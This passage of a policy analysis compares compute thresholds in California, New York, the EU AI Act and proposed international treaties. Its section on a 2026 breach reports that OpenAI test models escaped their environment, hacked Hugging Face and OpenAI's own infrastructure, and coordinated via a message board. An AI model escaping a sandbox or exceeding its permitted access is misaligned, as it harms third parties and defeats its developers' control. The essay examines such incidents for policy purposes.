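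New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a $100 million test for compute spending. The bill also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, if that training cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, including a revenue test of $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

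Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds yearly audits by outside firms. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* confirms that all three states use 10^26. It reports that only a handful of models exceed the number so far, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the analysts are right, some people will press the states to raise the number while others press them to lower it.

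### Anthropic's case for 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish explained why on 4 December, when he also gave the figures on Claude's training compute. According to IT之家, he argued that a rule based only on training compute can miss capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

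The statute supports the first part of the argument. Most of SB 53's duties apply to individual frontier models, so a company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations owes no transparency report for a later model that stays below that threshold. By Anthropic's own figures, California required no such report for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming developer with equally good methods could choose not to.

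McCandlish also blamed reliance on 10^26 for leaving a notorious security breach outside the rules. That claim is harder to support.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an unprecedented cyber incident. Monroy (2026) recounts in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that several OpenAI models had got out of a testing environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were looking for the answers to the test OpenAI had set them. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and that the models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

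OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers, according to KQED. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI ran the models as many separate agents. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

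At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law requires a developer to report an event only if it involves a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and is a "critical safety incident". Snow could have meant either requirement. For smaller models, the law merely encourages reports.

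A critical safety incident can take four forms:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury;
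- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

LawAI, a research group on law and AI, found that the first three forms do not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. LawAI considers the fourth possible but doubtful. The models did get around OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether breaking out through a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer. The exception for tests is also hard to apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking but not an escape.

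The breach would therefore probably have gone unreported even if California's threshold had been 10^25. McCandlish may still be right that the models were below 10^26, in which case the threshold would have excluded the breach before anyone consulted the list. Outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not published the models' training compute.

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, had the same compute threshold but a broader definition of an incident. It would have required developers to report a covered model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. The breach fits that definition much better. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener thinks the state should have kept the original bill. But if the models were under 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would not have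 covered them either.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the breach was reportable in the European Union, where the compute threshold is 10^25. This is less help in settling the question, because the European definition of an incident also differs from California's, and either difference could explain the result.

Efforts to repair California's law focused on incidents rather than the compute number. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who suspects that such rules would also hold back OpenAI's competitors. In September Newsom ordered his agencies to draft a wider definition that would include loss-of-control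 incidents such as this one (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). He also asked for proposals on an emergency shut-off, an idea from the bill he had vetoed (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

The state did not need SB 53 to go to court. By December the California Attorney General was suing OpenAI over the attack.

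### Sacks's objection to 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the lower threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that 10^25 would cover developers of much less capable systems, since the leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as much. Compliance has fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb more easily than small firms and independent developers, so a law meant for the leaders could protect them from competition.

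Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened the comparison with 10^27, because the gap is less than tenfold for some frontier models. Other companies' largest models may well be near 10^27, but a threshold suited only to those models would miss some of the strongest systems on the market.

Sacks is more convincing about who could cross the lower threshold. On Heim and Koessler's estimates, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost three or four million dollars by the end of 2026, which plenty of startups can raise. Strict safety rules are also costly. OpenAI told California that tighter security for training and testing had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If a legislature imposed such rules based on the 10^25 threshold alone, small companies would suffer much as Sacks predicts.

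Anthropic's proposal, however, concerns large developers, and California's SB 53 already separates them from smaller ones. If the state lowered the law's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and changed nothing else, a startup with $20 million in revenue would have to publish a page of basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and comply with the whistleblower rules. It would not need a safety framework or risk assessments, and it would not be subject to the law's civil penalties. These are light burdens for a company that has just spent millions on a training run. The objection would be stronger if legislators extended the heavier duties to every developer above the compute threshold, or later cut the revenue test to a level that growing startups reach.

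Neither side says much about how long a threshold of 10^25 would last. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, and the original threshold was already three years old. At that rate, matching a 10^26 model of October 2023 would take only about 4 × 10^23 operations by December 2026, or 3 × 10^24 if efficiency improves threefold a year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is below both the proposed threshold and the current one.

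Whether this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. In their findings for SB 53, California's legislators described a need to "track the frontier" while sparing smaller companies behind it, and for now 10^25 would do that better than 10^26. They also foresaw that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. If the aim is to cover every model above some fixed level of danger, 10^25 is probably already too high, and any threshold low enough would cover many of the developers Sacks wants to protect.

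### Capability and money in place of compute

Federal policy has moved away from a compute threshold. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. It contains no compute figure. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count based on what they can do, so using little compute does not exempt a model.

This approach leaves developers unsure, before training, whether the director will consider the result a frontier model, and outsiders can't check the decision as they could check a published number. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that disagrees can stay out of it. A legislature that wanted binding duties would have to give an official much more power over private companies, or write the capability tests into law, where they too would become outdated.

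Bills before Congress instead use tests based on a developer's revenue or spending. None had become law by early December 2026. A revenue test has an advantage over a compute threshold because better algorithms do not weaken it. When a company's models become more useful, its revenue tends to rise, which makes the test more likely to cover it. But a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything, and under SB 53 it would owe only the lighter duties.

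A test based on spending would cover that laboratory. If it counted all research spending, it would also cover experiments, but it would have the same labelling problem as Westover and Sheffield's proposed limit. It would also become outdated, as SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but they say it is unclear what form legislation will take. Trump has rejected calls for new safety rules and could veto a bill. For now, only the states have binding thresholds. A federal figure could still influence them indirectly, because California's Department of Technology must align the definition it recommends with any federal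 definition that suits the purposes of SB 53.

### California's proposed cap

California may go further before Congress does. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) outlines recommendations that the state published on 18 November. They include safety standards set by the state and continuing independent oversight. The state would also gain the power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

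Under the cap Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could limit that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Companies would also have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, usually within two days instead of 15. This reporting rule would cover another Hugging Face breach if the law also covered the model involved.

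The cap would be the closest thing in American law to a compute ceiling. Unlike the ceilings in draft treaties, it would limit a kind of research rather than the size of a model, and officials would choose the figure when they needed it. Because the limit is a share, it would also grow with the company. If the state capped automated research at 10 per cent and a developer then doubled its chips, the developer could double its automated research. Wiblin worries that companies will relabel the work, so he wants the law to define AI research carefully.

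None of this was law in early December 2026. The Legislature was due back on 7 December, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once but needs two-thirds of both houses. A bill passed in a special session would need only simple majorities and would take effect about three months after the session ended. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the recommendations, but he left out the cap when he listed the parts he welcomed.

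## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union already uses the threshold that Anthropic wants American lawmakers to adopt. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, whereas only the legislature can change California's. In 2025 outside experts advised the Commission to raise the threshold tenfold, but it has not yet done so.

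### What crossing the threshold means

The threshold applies to any company that develops a model and offers it in the EU (a "provider"), wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) sets out the provider's duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Providers that release their models openly are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but only for models below the threshold. The Commission can have a model recalled and can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

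Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the duties still apply. A provider that notifies before training has little evidence to offer, because the model does not exist yet. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, suggest that such a provider could compare the planned design with existing models.

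The Commission may also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. It considers such things as the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The company must therefore show why a model above the threshold should be exempt, while the Commission must show why a model below it should be covered.

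### Why 10^25

The first drafts of the AI Act covered AI systems and their uses. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the think tank CERRE, says that after ChatGPT and similar tools appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models and used training compute to decide which models to cover.

The EU published no calculation that leads to 10^25. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do and calls for "an initial threshold" to be adjusted over time. The Commission says the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then making for tens of millions of euros each. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts four models above 10^25, including GPT-4, at the end of 2023, when negotiators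 agreed on the Act, and none a year earlier. Unlike the American threshold, the European one therefore covered the leading models of its day.

The Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" makes the threshold hard to keep. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, but the threshold stays fixed, so it covers the newest large models along with a growing number that have fallen behind them.

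### Counting compute and modified models

*EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final versions of the Commission's 2025 guidelines, reports that any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model, even after release. The guidelines are not legally binding, but this rule should stop a company from restarting the count by renaming an updated model.

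Other companies can use much more compute to modify a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the second company could use 10^25, the threshold itself, without taking on any of a provider's duties. Often it will not know the original figure. The guidelines then set the limit at a third of 10^25 if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that exceeds the limit is responsible only for its modification.

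The one-third allowance is generous now that so much capability comes from later training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on the stages that trained it to reason, which is a quarter of what the earlier training took. If another company had added the same stages to DeepSeek's base model, it would have produced a model that was much better at reasoning and still counted as only a modifier under the compute test.

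Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both a hardware-based estimate and one from the 6ND formula. When all the details are known, the estimates agree well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a fuller count gives 4.06 × 10^25. When some details are missing, the two methods can differ by a factor of two, which would make it unclear whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. A dishonest provider could also invent two figures that agree. To detect this, the Commission would need records from cloud companies, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

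### The power to change the number

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member governments can block but not rewrite. The Commission could use one to raise or lower the number or to add further thresholds. However, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the Act has no formula for the adjustment. The Commission decides when a change is necessary, so its duty to revise the threshold has little force.

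Erben and three colleagues, including Heim of Heim and Koessler, wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, though it does not represent the Commission's position. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They wanted reviews twice a year and expected the threshold to rise regularly in line with the compute used in the largest training runs, which had been growing four- to fivefold a year. They considered lowering the threshold a last resort, since it would bring in many old models along with the new ones.

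The Commission has been slow to respond. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. That summer, lawmakers amended the AI Act and postponed many of the rules on high-risk uses of AI, but the National Law Review reports that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. In late November, the Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25, and no draft act to change it appears to have been published.

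Delaying an increase in the threshold has so far worked better for the Act than following the advice would have. If the Commission had raised the threshold four- or fivefold a year from December 2023, it would have reached between about 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 by December 2026. Either those yearly increases or a single increase to 10^26 would have exempted most of the Claude models of 2026.

Erben and colleagues had assumed that training runs were growing faster than methods were improving. They warned that the threshold might have to be lowered if methods began to improve faster than training runs grew. The later estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year suggests that this was already happening. They acknowledged that such advice dates quickly, writing that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

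### The forecast of model counts

The case for raising the threshold depends heavily on how many models it covers. Erben and colleagues projected the total number of models above 10^25 operations for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast is narrower and easier to check.

They first estimated how fast the total compute available for AI would grow. One analysis implied 3.4-fold growth a year, while the historical record of training compute implied 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the total compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, serving customers and other uses.

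Kumar and Manning then divided each year's training compute among models. They assumed that the largest model would usually take between 5 and 50 per cent of it. Models within a factor of ten of the largest, including the largest itself, would together take about 90 per cent, models in the next tenfold band about 9 per cent, and so on. This pattern was similar to the data from 2017 to 2023. They ran a simulation a thousand times, each time drawing models at random from each band until the band's share was used up.

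| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90 per cent range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These totals are worldwide, and the AI Act would cover fewer models because some never go on sale in the EU, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, so it probably misses a few.

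Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is weak support because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. In the best recent count they cite, Epoch AI found 30 models above 10^25 operations in April 2025, six of them released in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, well within the forecast range. But a count made in the same month as the forecast cannot test the predictions for later years. Such counts also rely mostly on outside estimates, which Anthropic now says are generally too high for its own models. An official list would be more reliable, and Article 52 requires the Commission to publish one while protecting trade secrets.

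The forecast depends on training runs continuing to grow. In the median case, two models exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. By the end of 2028, 27 models exceed 10^27 and three of those exceed 10^28. Since April 2025, however, OpenAI has made progress without runs on that scale in GPT-5, as has Anthropic in most of its 2026 models. According to Mondaq, only a handful of models were above 10^26 in July 2026. The forecast is for 24 by the end of that year, and for at least 12 in 95 per cent of simulations. A few large models may have gone unnoticed, but the median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 for 2028 now looks too high.

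The figure of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP is less doubtful, because developers who make their training runs smaller can do more of them. A developer with 10^27 FLOP available could train ten models at 10^26 or fifty at 2 × 10^25, and all fifty would count. The total would fall short only if companies put much less of their compute into released models than Kumar and Manning assumed, or if good models commonly needed less than 10^25. The second has begun to happen, as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp shows.

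### A threshold tied to the largest model

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date. Every few months, a regulator would look up the compute used to train the largest model so far, and the rule would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much. If the largest had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Once someone trained a model with 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26.

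The moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady. The median forecast is that it would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 6 to 35. The figure of 165 models above 10^25 is a running total, so a fairer comparison is with the number that would newly cross 10^25 each year, about 22 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. Over the four years, the moving threshold would catch about 60 models and the fixed one about 140.

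Erben and colleagues considered a similar rule and saw several problems with it. Developers planning a model could not be sure whether the rule would cover it. A leading laboratory could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, since news of one enormous run would exempt smaller models, including its own. The rule also does not account for better methods, a problem that looks serious after the events of 2026. If the largest models had used about 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks claimed, the moving threshold would have been 10^26 and would have missed most of the year's Claude models.

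### Raising the number, lowering it or adding criteria

The practical argument for a higher threshold is that the Commission has few people to evaluate models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Kumar and Manning's median estimate of 77 models by the end of the year would mean about two models for each staff member. The unit would struggle if every model needed a thorough evaluation.

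The Act makes companies do most of the testing, and the AI Office can choose what to investigate. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office began on 29 August by sending formal questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring to a group of providers that reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Many models above 10^25 operations also come from the same few companies, which can reuse much of their safety work from one model to the next.

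Raising the threshold might create more work for the Commission. If it were 10^26, the Commission would have to designate each capable model below it individually and defend the decision. At 10^25, a provider that wants an exemption has to argue for it, and the Commission only has to judge the argument. Because the Commission's staff is so small, this is a good reason to keep the current threshold and readily exempt old models that have proved harmless.

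Lowering the threshold would cover efficient newcomers such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but a serious drawback is that it would also cover many other models. By Kumar and Manning's count, 19 models were above 10^24 operations at the end of 2023, and only four were above 10^25. Many of the models added today would be old or unremarkable, and some would come from small companies.

The remaining option is to measure capability. Article 51 already allows the Commission to supplement the threshold with benchmarks, and *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks for a capability test as an alternative to compute. But it concedes that benchmarks become outdated too quickly to give legal certainty yet, and it supports compute for now because compute is easier to track than data. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds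 for advanced AI systems* (2025) were also divided over what role compute thresholds should play.

The Commission's most precise tool for a strong model below 10^25 operations is individual designation, which can cover that model without also covering hundreds of others. Designation requires clear criteria and people to apply them, but the Commission made the criteria a lower priority in February 2026.

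## Proposed treaties that would ban training above a fixed amount

No government has adopted a compute ceiling. Most people who propose one fear that AI systems much more capable than humans could escape control and cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building such a system, so rules that only require reporting or testing would not satisfy them.

### Ceilings that fall and ceilings that rise

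Supporters of a ceiling disagree about whether it should rise or fall over time. A treaty text published in 2024 would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Its parties would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling. The text acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve, so the ceiling would presumably fall, but it sets no schedule. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. AI hardware would report its computation directly to the agency.

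A proposal from 2023 would let the ceiling rise by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 58 per cent, each year until 2050:

log10(ceiling) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The formula gives 10^24 FLOP for 2022, about 6 × 10^24 for 2026 and 4 × 10^29 for 2050. The proposer wanted a simple common target, like the 2°C limit in the Paris climate agreement. Supporters also worried that under a fixed ceiling, chips would keep getting cheaper while nobody could use them for larger runs. If the ban ended or somebody broke it, a developer could jump far ahead at once. A ceiling that rises slightly faster than hardware improves keeps that jump small.

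This ceiling would have been too strict at first. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which the formula would not have allowed until 2029, and one critic objected that every other developer would have to accept second-class status until then. In the long run, the ceiling would have been too loose. If methods improve sixfold a year, the best system permitted each year would match one trained with the previous year's methods and 9.5 times the previous year's compute limit.

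### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the halt.

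| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of approval and monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The count covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Low-precision operations count in full, so developers could not reduce the total by lowering precision. For each run in the monitored range, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list.

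Anyone could keep using a model trained before the agreement, whatever its size. Developers have published the parameters of many such models, so nobody could now stop people from running them. Further training is easier to stop, so it has its own cap of 10^23 FLOP. By the 6ND formula, that would let a trillion-parameter model learn from about 17 billion more tokens, a thousandth of the text in the 10^26 example at the start. This is enough to bring the model up to date. It would not have covered the training that taught DeepSeek's R1 to reason, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP if it was a fifth of R1's total training compute.

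The agreement also limits hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner with no more than that could exceed the training limit only very slowly.

### Why the ceiling is below existing models

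When Scher and colleagues wrote, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than the proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 had used about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a system that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws can't show this, because they forecast only prediction loss and assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. It doesn't believe that the models of 2025 were dangerous in this sense, but it wanted the limit to sit some margin below them.

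MIRI also left a margin for delay, because it imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, when 10^24 FLOP would produce a better model. A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce, since a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. *AI breakout time* also argues for a low ceiling, drawing on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, because the further a violator starts from a dangerous system, the longer other countries have to respond.

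The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But the cost of rebuilding a battleship does not fall sixfold in a year, as the compute needed to match an existing AI model might. The proposed ceiling is a quarter of the compute used to train R1. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, developers could match R1 within the ceiling after 15 months, or after nine months if the improvement is sixfold. At the faster rate, this became possible by the late summer of 2026, with no agreement signed. If the forecast for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was right, a developer could probably match that model by now with less than a third of the permitted compute. The ceiling would have to be lowered before it took effect to rule out the same capabilities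 as when it was proposed.

The draft does let the director of the coalition's technical body change the thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto on the council. This process is much faster than passing a new statute in California, but the veto would let either country block a lasting change. A country with better algorithms than its rival would have an obvious reason to veto a cut.

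### Limits on algorithm research

Because of this, Scher and colleagues pair the ceiling with restrictions on research. These would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching forbidden work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

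If training methods keep becoming three to six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the agreement takes effect will take 10^22 within about two and a half to four years. A group with 16 unmonitored H100s could then train, in a week, a system that the ceiling originally prevented anyone from training. Lowering the ceiling would no longer help, because enforcing it would require inspectors to search for ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

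They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold on its own. A government would see steady progress weakening the compute limit, but a discovery like the transformer could make the limit ineffective with little warning.

A ceiling might slow research without a separate ban on it if finding better methods takes a lot of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he took the paper that introduced it and added up the compute used to train every model in the experiments. The transformer needed about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute because they were faster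 ways of doing the same calculation. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips.

Training GPT-2 took about a thousandth of the maximum compute that MIRI's proposed agreement would allow, and eight H100s are half the number it would leave unmonitored. This suggests that the agreement's hardware rules alone would have left researchers free to make at least half of the discoveries.

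Barnett's figures are too low because they leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites evidence that several of the most important innovations have different effects at small and large scale, so researchers with only a few chips could not be sure which of their ideas mattered. The compute used to develop published innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. But researchers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a Llama model that was no more capable took 31 million on better chips. Llama's training may have been unusually inefficient, but the gap is large. A ceiling would probably slow algorithm research somewhat, but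 this evidence doesn't suggest that it would stop it.

### What enforcement would demand

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer their families asylum, interview researchers, search homes and computers under international warrants, and run sting operations against people willing to join a secret project. Companies with the relevant skills could have auditors on site, monitoring software on employees' devices, and AI systems reading their code. Reviewers could read some papers before publication. The list also includes polygraphs, although Scher notes that scientists have not found them reliable for screening. He presents these measures as options and expects some to prove undesirable.

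How intrusive this would be depends on how many people it covered. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Governments have managed groups of that size before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But machine learning has been taught more widely than bomb design ever was. Tens of millions of people may know the basics, and nearly five million have taken one popular online course.

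The legal precedents are also shaky. American law treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that treated encryption as a weapon. That treatment ended in 1996 as businesses came to need encryption, which makes it a weak precedent for banning something businesses already want.

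Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a tenth of the effort would reduce the yearly gain from sixfold to about 20 per cent, and the ceiling would take 13 years, instead of 15 months, to become ten times weaker. That would make a long halt plausible. But progress would probably fall by less than effort, because rival companies now duplicate much of each other's work and the remaining researchers would pick the most promising ideas.

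AI systems that do research are a bigger difficulty. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence, so the agreement could leave their use unrestricted. By October 2026 METR was attributing most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI assistance. An agreement signed now on the same terms would let everyone keep the models that provide this assistance. Inspectors would have to watch what people did with these models, and a copied model is much harder to find than a human researcher. Scher's list includes monitoring the content of AI use for forbidden research. He adds that people would object less to monitoring machines than to monitoring scientists, but the machines' conversations are mostly with people, so people would be monitored too.

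### A shrinking ability to restrain AI

If changes in training methods and hardware would both weaken a future limit on training, waiting has a drawback even for a government that doesn't yet want a limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) analyzes 15 ways states could lose the ability to restrain AI and whether states could reverse each one.

Barnett considers four of them reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to admit inspectors. Six would be difficult to undo, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them. The last five are almost impossible to reverse. For example, people can't unlearn a better algorithm or prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage.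 Once a dangerous model existed, a limit on training would no longer be enough. Barnett thinks that without some limits on research, governments could not hold AI back for more than a few months.

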